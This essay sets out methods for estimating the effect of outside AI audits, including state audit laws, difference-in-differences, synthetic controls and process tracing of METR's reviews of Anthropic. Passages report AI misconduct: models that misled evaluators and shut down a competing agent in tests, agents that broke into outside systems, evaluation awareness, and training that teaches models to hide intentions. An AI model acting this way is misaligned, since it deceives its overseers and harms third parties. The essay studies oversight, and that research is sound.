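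A trial may have to end early if the organisations assigned to wait want to join sooner. *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* (Brubakk, Vist and colleagues, 2015) found only one randomised trial, which assigned 10 South African hospitals to start accreditation and 10 to wait. The waiting hospitals wanted to join, so the researchers cut the follow-up short, and the largest hospital didn't complete the study. Compliance with the accreditor's own standards rose sharply, but seven of the eight quality indicators showed little or no effect. Losing even one developer would seriously damage a trial of six, so the companies should agree in advance how long each will wait.

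Anthropic and OpenAI already host evaluators, which leaves at most four signatories whose joining order could be randomised. Four developers joining one at a time have 24 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. At Anthropic and OpenAI, researchers could still randomise which risk area evaluators examine next, or which minor releases they see before launch.

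## Using new audit laws as natural experiments

Legislators can require an audit without the developer's consent. When a law covers only some companies, or takes effect on a fixed date, researchers can treat it as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that roughly approximates random assignment. Coverage is rarely random, because legislators choose whom to cover for a reason. The new audit laws cover the biggest AI developers, which would probably have changed differently from small ones even without the laws.

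### Who must be audited, and from when

Illinois is so far the only US state that makes frontier developers hire an outside auditor.

| Rule | Who falls under it | Outside review required? | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same companies | No | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
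| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same companies | Yes, a yearly compliance audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want a state credential | No | Criteria due 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells certain AI audits in California | No, but auditors must register | Registry due 1 December 2027, registration compulsory from 2029 |
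| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Yes, with exceptions | Published July 2025 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developers above set levels of revenue and AI spending | Yes | Introduced July 2026, not passed |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must be audited if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small lab with a rich parent company needs an auditor too. The auditor reports any material departures from the law and recommends improvements, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

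Illinois' audits and its duty to publish a safety framework start on the same day in January 2028. For most large developers, the audit will be the main new duty, because California has required frameworks from much the same companies since January 2026, and DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar apart from Illinois' audits. This overlap should let researchers separate the effects of the audits from those of the frameworks, which would normally be impossible when both duties start together.

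New York requires developers only to describe how they use third parties. Josephine Schwab objects in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that a developer can meet this requirement whether its evaluators are rigorous or perfunctory.

California's two newest laws, signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but don't require developers to use one. From 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with California law, according to Mondaq. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations". It also gives developers a reason to buy audits, because in a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. An executive order of 18 September brought the preparations forward, setting deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the credential's criteria and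 1 December 2027 for key work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

California may soon go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that on 18 November the experts convened under the order recommended compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment. They also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December. If California starts requiring audits in 2027, the Illinois date will no longer clearly separate the periods before and after audits became mandatory.

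The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A signatory can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. Researchers could compare Meta with the signatories, but any difference would also reflect whatever led Meta to refuse.

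### The FRONTIER Act

A federal law could replace much of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, has two tiers that matter for audits. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to assess them continuously. If enough companies fell into the lower tier, researchers could compare yearly audits alone with yearly audits plus continuous assessment.

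The bill as introduced would have barred states from imposing new audit duties. On 19 November Trahan, one of its two main authors, released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full revised text isn't public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

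The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it. At a panel on 1 December, two of the three speakers doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). For now, researchers should plan around the Illinois date. Even if a federal law passes, Illinois will accept compliance with it as a substitute only if it includes equivalent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

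### Difference-in-differences

The most common way to study a law like this is to subtract the change among companies outside the law from the change among companies under it:

effect = (covered after − covered before) − (others after − others before)

The formula uses only changes, so it doesn't matter if the covered developers started with more safeguards. But the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law both groups would have improved by the same amount.

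Suppose researchers score developers against a fixed checklist of safeguards at three equally spaced times. These figures are invented.

| | One period earlier | Just before audits | After audits begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 22% | 40% | 70% |
| Other developers | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Gap | 2 points | 10 points | 25 points |

Covered developers gained 30 points after the audits began and developers not covered gained 15, which suggests an effect of 15 points. But the gap had already grown by 8 points in the period before. If it would have grown by another 8 without the audits, the law's effect is only 7 points. If the growth without audits could plausibly have been from 4 to 12 points, the effect is between 3 and 11.

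Subtracting the 8 points is right only if they were unrelated to the law. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, about 18 months before the first audits. If the earlier period began after the signing, covered developers may have pulled ahead because they were preparing for audits. The law's effect would then include the 8 points and total 23. The same six percentages are therefore consistent with an effect of 7, 15 or 23 points, depending on why the gap was growing. Researchers can narrow that range only with scores from before companies expected the law.

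The estimated effect also depends on whether researchers compare percentage-point changes or proportional ones. Covered developers cut the share of safeguards they lacked from 60% to 30%, while the others cut theirs from 70% to 55%, or by about a fifth. If covered developers would have made the same proportional cut without the law, they would still have lacked 47%, and the effect would be 17 points instead of 15. Neither scale is obviously correct, so researchers should pick one before they see the results.

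With so few companies, the estimates would also be very uncertain. Suppose each group has six companies, and gains within a group have a standard deviation of 12 points. A 95% interval for the 15-point estimate runs from about 0 to 30. Correcting for the earlier trend adds uncertainty, because the trend estimate also comes from only six companies per group. If gains in the two periods vary independently, the interval for the 7-point estimate runs from about −15 to 29.

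### Event studies

An event study measures the gap between the groups in every period, not just before and after the law, which makes early preparation easier to see. The invented figures below show how much more covered developers have improved than the others since the first half of 2026.

| Half-year | Extra gain by covered developers |
|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | 0 |
| Second half of 2026 | 2 |
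| First half of 2027 | 4 |
| Second half of 2027 | 9 |
| First half of 2028 | 12 |
| Second half of 2028 | 13 |

The law added 4 points by the end of 2028 when measured from the second half of 2027, the last period before audits, but 13 points when measured from before the governor signed it. The jump in late 2027 looks like developers preparing for the audits, although a frightening incident that mainly affected large developers could produce the same pattern.

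A convincing event study needs the gap between the groups to be flat for several periods before companies could have known about the law. Here there is only one such period. Researchers would have to assume that the groups would have stayed parallel without the law, and that no other event affected just one of them. A flat gap would support the first assumption but not prove it, because random variation among a handful of companies can hide a real trend.

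SB 315 will also create new start dates after 2028. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and have to retain an auditor 90 days later, from about 1 April. Researchers could line up developers by their own start dates, which would help separate the effect of audits from events that affected everyone in early 2028. They should compare each newcomer with developers that don't yet need an auditor, because those already under audit may still be changing their practices in response. If audits add 5 points in the first year and another 5 in the second, a newcomer and a company in its second year would both gain 5 points, and comparing them would show no effect.

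### Revenue thresholds

A developer with $510 million in revenue needs an auditor and one with $490 million doesn't, though the two may be nearly identical. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers look for a jump in safeguards at the revenue cut-off. They have to assume that companies don't adjust their revenue to stay below the cut-off and that nothing else changes at that level of revenue.

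The second assumption is false for AI, because all three state laws set heavier duties at $500 million. A jump in 2028 would show the combined effect of frameworks, incident reports and audits. Researchers could estimate the effect of audits alone by also measuring the jump in 2027, when large developers already have most of the other duties. If developers just above the line have 6 more safeguards than those just below it in 2027, and 9 more in 2028, audits would account for 3.

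The lack of companies near the line is a much harder problem. Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is expensive, and most organisations that can afford it either earn far more than $500 million or belong to a company that does. A start-up's revenue may also go from $300 million one year to $900 million the next without ever landing near the cut-off. I would be surprised if

 more than two or three developers fell between $400 million and $600 million in any one year.

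### Synthetic controls

When no single company makes a good comparison, researchers can build one from several. A synthetic control is a weighted average of uncovered companies, with weights chosen so that the average matches the covered company's past. Say a covered developer had 40% of the checklist before audits. Of two uncovered developers, one had 50% and the other 20%. Giving them weights of two-thirds and one-third produces a match:

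(2/3 × 50) + (1/3 × 20) = 40

If the two comparison developers later score 62% and 32%, the synthetic developer scores 52%. If the real developer scores 70%, that would suggest an effect of 18 percentage points.

Researchers should match the whole path over several periods, because a match at one moment is easy to get and proves little. They also have to assume that the weights would have kept working after the law began, and that the uncovered developers didn't copy the covered one. Often there will be no match. If every uncovered developer had less than 40%, no average of them could reach 40%, and this is quite likely when the law covers the largest companies.

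To test the result, researchers repeat the analysis as if each uncovered company in turn were the covered one, and count how often the effect is at least as large. Small numbers limit this test, as they do the lotteries among six developers. With nine comparison companies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1.

### The same few companies under every law

Researchers can't measure how audit laws affect frontier safeguards by comparing people or firms on either side of a state border, as they usually can with state laws. A developer that sells to customers in Illinois must have its company-wide framework audited, and it will probably ship the same model in Indiana. Researchers have to compare companies instead, but much the same companies fall under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and most of them have also signed the EU code. That leaves only the starting dates for separating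 one law's effect from another's.

The largest developers also promised, in the White House accord, to have external auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois requires them. If they keep that promise, their audits will go from voluntary to compulsory in 2028. A small effect would then show that making audits compulsory added little for companies that already had auditors, but not that audits themselves have little effect.

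Companies outside the law are a poor comparison group for those it covers. They have less money and fewer safety staff, and those that release open-weight models can't use some of the safeguards on the checklist. They may also improve their safeguards because they are copying the audited companies or expect the law to cover them soon, which would make audits look less effective.

### New York City's hiring audits

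Some algorithm audit laws have been in force long enough to study. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish the results. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants.

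The law covers only tools that "substantially assist" a hiring decision, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit might therefore be breaking the law, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might not use such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". It makes a difference-in-differences study nearly impossible, because researchers can't tell which employers belong in the covered group.

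Even with a perfect list, the effect would be hard to detect. Suppose all 391 employers fell under the law, and each of the 18 published audits reduced the gap in selection rates between groups of applicants by 10 percentage points. The average reduction across all 391 would be less than half a percentage point. To detect it, researchers would need about 470 times as many employers as they would if every employer had complied.

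The published audits are probably not typical either. Nearly all reported that the less-favoured group was selected at more than 80% of the rate of the most-favoured one, the usual rule of thumb for acceptable hiring. The tools might be that fair, or employers with worse results might have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) draws on interviews with auditors and other experts, and concludes that the law failed to make hiring fairer. The law requires employers to publish a bad result but not to stop using the tool. Some auditors said the law had led companies to adopt wider responsible-AI practices. This is weak evidence because auditors sell such services. Still, a study that counted only published audits would miss any such benefit.

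Poor enforcement seems to have been part of the problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems. Revenue and computing power determine who needs an audit, and from 2027 the state must publish a list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement. But its penalties are modest, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that needs an audit. Researchers should therefore record whether each audit took place and what the auditor could examine, rather than assume that every developer complied.

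### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit. The first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors rate compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the overall result is fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations or justify not doing so. This gives the public something close to the log of findings that AI assurance lacks.

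These documents can show which recommendations platforms accepted, but not what the platforms would have done without an auditor. The first 19 services became subject to the audit requirement together in 2023, at the same time as many other new duties. Nobody had audited them against the same obligations before, so the first reports have no earlier scores to compare with. Smaller platforms don't have to be audited, so researchers have no comparable reports for them.

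The 45-million threshold has also been contested in court. Zalando, an online clothes shop, sued the European Commission in 2023, arguing that it had overcounted Zalando's users, and lost in 2025. AI developers could similarly dispute how many operations went into training a model, which would be even harder for outsiders to check than a shop's visitor numbers.

### When choosing an audit is a signal

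An audit can affect trust by giving outsiders a more reliable account of the company. A voluntary audit can also affect trust because choosing to have one suggests that the company has little to hide, but a compulsory audit involves no such choice.

In *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*, Lennox and Pittman (2011) used a change in British law to separate the effect of assurance from the effect of choosing to be audited. In 2004 the UK stopped requiring many private companies to have financial audits. Companies that kept their audits offered the same assurance as before, but could show for the first time that they wanted an audit. Their credit ratings rose, while the ratings of companies that dropped the audit fell.

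Suppose every company had a rating of 60 under the old law. After the change, the ratings of companies that keep the audit rise to 65, and the ratings of those that drop it fall to 50. The 5-point rise estimates the value of the signal that keeping the audit sends. The 10-point fall is harder to interpret because it combines the lost assurance with the bad impression that dropping an audit makes. The main threat to the first estimate is that companies that keep the audit may also be improving in other ways raters can see.

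This change will happen in reverse in Illinois. A developer that already has a voluntary audit in 2027 will keep the assurance in 2028 but lose some of the credit for volunteering. If trust in that developer then falls relative to trust in developers that had no auditor before, part of the shift would come from the lost credit and the rest from the assurance the others had gained. Developers could still stand out by accepting more scrutiny than the law requires, such as evaluators with employee-like access.

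California's voluntary system may send a weaker signal than the British one. An audit can help a company in court, so developers that expect lawsuits have an extra reason to buy one, and those developers may not be the most careful. The British result also concerns what lenders believed, so it is more relevant to trust in AI companies than to their safeguards.

### Comparisons to set up before 2028

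No comparison group is good enough by itself, but five could be useful together.

| Comparison group | What it would help estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million | The effect of audits and the other duties of large developers | Few, young and fast-growing |
| Developers that pass $500 million after 2028 | The effect of starting audits earlier | They may prepare while they wait |
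| Large developers that already had thorough outside review | What compulsion adds where review was thin | Volunteers differ from the rest |
| Safeguards outside the audit at the same developers | Extra progress in the audited areas | Staff may move to the audited areas |
| Large foreign developers with no business in Illinois | The effect of audits on large companies | Their own governments' rules change too |

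The fourth is probably the most useful, because it doesn't require two companies to be alike. SB 315 concerns catastrophic risks, such as weapons or cyberattacks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It mostly doesn't cover safeguards against small-scale fraud or self-harm. Researchers could measure the difference in progress between the two kinds of safeguards at covered developers, then subtract the same difference at other developers.

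In the worked example, covered developers gained 30 points on the audited safeguards and the others gained 15. Suppose they gained 18 and 9 points on safeguards outside the audit. The estimate is then

(30 − 18) − (15 − 9) = 6 points

Subtracting the change in a developer's unaudited safeguards from the change in its audited ones removes the effect of anything that makes the company improve across the board, such as a larger safety budget. The estimate would still be too high if covered developers neglected the unaudited safeguards to prepare for the auditor, and too low if the audit improved both kinds.

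All of these comparisons need scores from before the audits, and preferably from before July 2026. Researchers can reconstruct many of them from old safety frameworks and system cards. The scorers shouldn't know which companies the law covers. The 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used would be a reasonable starting point for scoring written commitments. Scores shouldn't depend only on whether a developer follows its own framework, because, as Schwab points out, a developer can make that easier by promising less.

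Before 2028, researchers should also collect:

- the dates of outside reviews at each developer, with what the reviewers could see and publish
- each developer's revenue, number of safety staff and estimated training computation
- how long experts take to break each developer's safeguards, with the same access and subject matter every time
- public trust in each developer, measured with the same questions each year.

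SB 315 will supply some of the first item, because from 2027 it requires large developers to summarise in machine-readable form how far third parties were involved in assessing each new frontier model. Other state records will be less useful. The Illinois agency's first yearly report isn't due until January 2029 and will contain only anonymised, aggregated incident data. Developers' regular summaries of the risks from internal use are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so researchers who want them would need an agreement with the state.

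Researchers should run the attack tests first. In 2029 they can still score a 2026 safety framework, but they can measure how long an attack on a 2026 safeguard takes only if the developer has kept that safeguard.

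## Tracing single decisions with documents and forecasts

A developer's old plans, drafts and minutes are worth keeping along with its old safeguards, because researchers can use them to study a single decision without a comparison group. In this method, called process tracing, the researcher lists the possible explanations for the decision, works out which records each would have left behind, and looks for those records.

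### Which records to look for

If a developer adds a filter two weeks after an evaluator reports a flaw, the report may have caused the change, or the developer may already have been planning it.

| Record | If the report caused the change | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Plans from before the report | No filter, or one due much later | The filter, with a similar date |
| Engineering ticket | Opened after the report, and describes the same flaw | Opened earlier, or describes another flaw |
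| Minutes of the decision | Give the finding as a reason | Give an incident, a customer or an internal test |
| Products the evaluator didn't test | No similar change, unless they share the flaw | Similar changes in the same weeks |

Some records are stronger evidence than others. If an engineer opened the ticket for the filter a month before the evaluator arrived, the report almost certainly didn't cause the filter. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this kind of check a hoop test, because an explanation that fails it is rejected. Minutes that record the decision to add the filter and cite the report are closer to a smoking gun, since a company would seldom write them if the report hadn't influenced the decision. The absence of such minutes proves little, because many minutes are brief. Public thanks to the evaluator provide almost no evidence, since most companies would offer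 them whether or not the report had changed anything.

### METR's five reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders can rarely see such records. The best public substitute is METR's five reviews of the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports. The first two concern sabotage, meaning actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe.

| Review published | What METR reviewed | METR's conclusion |
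|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was low |
| March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Section on automated R&D in the February risk report | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Section on misalignment in the August risk report | Agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but found the evidence far from adequate |
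| November 2026 | Section on automated R&D in the August risk report | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in all five reviews, so there is no reversed conclusion to trace. The models were already in use when METR reviewed them, so the reviews could not have affected the decision to start using them. In March, Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without that evidence, which a reviewer working before the release would not have had.

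### What changed between drafts

For the first three reviews, METR published enough to compare the problems it found before and after Anthropic responded. The October counts are METR's own, and the others come from adding up the issues in each pair of reviews. METR calls an issue significant if it creates meaningful doubt about a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion.

| Review | Significant issues | Minor issues | Changes to Anthropic's text |
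|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 | A corrected account of how training affected the model's reasoning, and more detail on how the models compare |
| March 2026 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 | Revised passages on how a model could acquire bad goals and what abilities sabotage would require |
| May 2026 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 | An expected correction to a survey result, and the expected addition of the word "modest" |

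The October correction is the most important of these. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on what it wrote while reasoning, because such training can teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

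This is good evidence of influence because each step explains the next, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have rechecked its answer that month if nobody had asked. METR had also proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure of this kind, and Anthropic suggested steps toward this for future models. Those steps would change its practice, though METR doesn't say whether its proposal prompted them.

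The March pair shows how much a developer can change in six days, which is long enough to rewrite an argument but rarely long enough to run new experiments or build a safeguard. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR sent Anthropic its draft on 25 February and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. After reviewing the revised text, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's current training is unlikely to give a model dangerous goals. It remained uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide such goals from Anthropic's tests. Its nine recommendations were the same in both versions.

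The May changes were smaller. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five of them first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted the five to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from its correspondence with Anthropic, so it very probably deserves credit for the correction. But the second version of METR's review only anticipated the changes, so a researcher should check that Anthropic made them.

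The number of issues can fall without the developer changing anything. In March, METR dropped or downgraded some issues because Anthropic had explained something privately, without changing its report.

Another complication is that Anthropic's own reviewers may have prompted some of the same revisions as METR. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with an internal review by two other employees. That review is a rough record of what Anthropic would have noticed without METR, so a researcher could compare it with the issues METR raised, one by one, as with the sealed lists. But METR saw a draft of the review, so the two lists weren't independent.

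### From one report to the next

Recommendations that take months to carry out should show up in the next report. Three of METR's can be followed this way.

The first concerns the staff survey. In March, METR asked for a more rigorous way to rule out dangerous abilities. In May it added that Anthropic should survey more people, use neutral wording and offer more precise answer choices, since the lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%". It also suggested measuring other things, such as how quickly algorithms were becoming more efficient. Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, changed the threshold for automated AI research, so employees in any later survey would be answering a different question.

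By November the evidence was much better. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. Although this matches METR's advice, METR probably did more to get the evidence examined by an outsider than to get it collected. McCandlish said Anthropic began the process because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and the company was already monitoring for signs of acceleration in the spring, when it shared some results with METR for the May review.

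The second recommendation was to investigate evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. METR raised the problem in October 2025 and made it part of its main disagreement in March. In the August report, Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument and concedes that its methods for measuring it are imperfect (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). METR may have contributed to these admissions, but other evaluators had by then published similar findings about other companies' models, and Anthropic would have found the subject hard to avoid anyway.

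The third would have changed a safeguard. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, instead of 10%. Anthropic later extended its monitoring, and the timing and content of that change fit the advice. But the change also came after the company's own models had broken into other organisations' systems, which would have been reason enough to make it. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need Anthropic's monitoring plans from June, before the incidents became known. If those plans already included wider coverage, METR's advice would be a much more likely cause.

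One documented effect came before METR had reported or recommended anything. Anthropic disclosed three of those break-ins on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was assembling material to share with METR in August when it noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is an example of the anticipation pathway. It is also about as close to conclusive evidence as public documents get, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent a story in which it had overlooked something.

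The order of events can also rule out influence. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change to newer models' behaviour in tests, where Claude Mythos 5 misled evaluators and shut down a competing agent. METR had agreed with the "very low" rating in March, and its review of the misalignment section came out two months after the change, so METR is very unlikely to have prompted it.

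Sorted by what changed, the cases look like this.

| What changed | Clearest case | Evidence that METR caused it | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The corrected survey result | Strong | Anthropic might have noticed later |
| Evidence | The corrected answer about training, and the fourth incident | Strong | Anthropic might have noticed later |
| Safeguards | Wider monitoring of internal agents | Weak | Anthropic's own incidents |
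| Deployment decisions | None known | None | – |

METR's influence is easiest to establish for the changes that required the least from Anthropic. Reviews may mostly improve documents, or changes to documents may be easier to trace from public sources, because METR publishes its comments on Anthropic's text while Anthropic keeps its engineering plans private.

A year of reviews also hasn't brought the evidence up to METR's standard. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This doesn't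 show that the earlier reviews failed, because the models had become more capable and needed stronger evidence. METR also had less access this time, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it had less chance to settle its doubts by asking questions.

### Putting a probability on a trace

Researchers can agree that evidence is "strong" or "weak" and still disagree a lot about how much it supports an explanation. To use Bayes' rule, they have to state how likely each record would be under each explanation.

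Suppose a developer has added a safeguard after a review, and a researcher gives a prior probability of 0.3 that the review was the cause. The minutes then show that the safeguard was absent from the plans a week before the review, and that the developer later added it and cited the review. The researcher thinks that records like these would exist with probability 0.6 if the review was the cause and 0.05 if it wasn't. The posterior probability is

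(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.18 ÷ 0.215 ≈ 0.84

The records are 12 times as likely under one explanation as under the other (0.6 ÷ 0.05). This ratio determines how much the records shift the researcher's odds between the two explanations, but the final odds also depend on the prior.

| Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 |

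Someone who thinks reviews almost never change safeguards would still be doubtful after reading the minutes. Several people should therefore write down their priors before anyone opens the files, and the study should report the full range of posteriors.

The 0.05 needs as much justification as the prior. It could be the product of a 25% chance that a safeguard with some other cause would be missing from plans a week earlier and a 20% chance that the developer would then cite the review anyway (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05). If the developer cites outside reviews out of habit, the second figure might be 80%, which would raise the 0.05 to 0.2 and lower the posterior from 0.84 to 0.56.

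The researcher should also decide in advance how to interpret other records. The probabilities in each column below add to 1 because one of the three must turn up.

| What the researcher finds | Probability if the review was the cause | Probability if it wasn't | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from plans, then added with the review cited | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Absent from plans, then added with no mention of the review | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
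| Already in the plans | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the suspicious timing and the lack of any mention of the review cancel out, so the researcher's estimate stays at 0.3. The third row is above zero because a review can influence plans before it officially starts. For example, a few METR employees had commented informally on early drafts of Anthropic's pilot report before the 2025 review began.

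It is easy to count the same evidence twice. A press release that repeats the minutes adds almost no evidence, but a researcher who treated it as a second independent record of equal strength would raise their probability estimate from 0.84 to 0.98.

The posteriors for several traced safeguards can be added to estimate how many of them the reviews caused. If the posteriors for ten safeguards sum to 4.2, the expected number is 4.2. The ten should be a random sample, or all the safeguards added in a given period, because people tend to trace cases where influence already looks likely.

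### Forecasting what would have happened

Process tracing relies on whatever records people kept. Researchers can also create a record by asking people to forecast a developer's decisions before an evaluator's findings arrive and again afterwards.

The forecasters should include insiders, who know the developer's plans, and outsiders, who have less to gain from a particular answer. Each gives probabilities for questions with clear answers, such as whether the developer will release a model by 1 June, or whether unvetted users will be able to use it for hacking tasks. If the average probability of a release by 1 June is 0.9 before the forecasters see the findings and 0.4 afterwards, they expect the findings to make a release by that date much less likely.

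Other news can move forecasts in the same weeks, so researchers could show the findings to a random half of the outside forecasters and give everyone the rest of the news. If a chip shortage lowers the average probability from 0.9 to 0.8 among those who haven't seen the findings, and the average falls from 0.9 to 0.4 among those who have, the findings account for 0.4 of the second group's 0.5 drop.

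### Scoring and calibration

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 0.7 to a safeguard that the developer then added scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and one who gave 0.2 scores 0.64. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21 if they report 0.7, but 0.25 if they exaggerate to 0.9.

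Researchers also need to know whether the forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Insiders are often too optimistic about launch dates. If only 60% of the releases they call 90% likely happen on time, the "before" figure in the example should be 0.6. In that case the findings lowered the probability by 0.2 rather than 0.5, assuming the later forecast was accurate. Checking calibration takes many questions, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% on 20 questions could easily be right on 10 to 18 of them.

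Research on forecasting study results gives some reason for optimism. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts to predict how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort at a dull task. The experts' average forecast was close to the real results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Senior and often-cited academics did no better than the rest. Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested 54 programmes for getting people to the gym, but outside judges failed to predict which would work best. Both studies concern average behaviour in large groups. A single decision by a company's leaders may be harder to predict, or easier for someone who has seen their plans. Averaging many forecasts makes sense either way.

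METR's criticisms of Anthropic's staff survey apply here too. The forecasting survey should have a neutral title and let forecasters give any percentage, and researchers shouldn't follow up only with those whose answers are inconvenient. Based on its own experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that employees would be calibrated at all about what AI does for their work.

### Leaks and shaded answers

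Researchers should collect the first forecasts before the evaluator starts work. For the May review, METR began work on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and shared a draft on 14 April. The review came out on 8 May. Forecasts collected from Anthropic's staff in mid-April would have looked to the public like predictions made beforehand, although the staff could already have known most of the findings.

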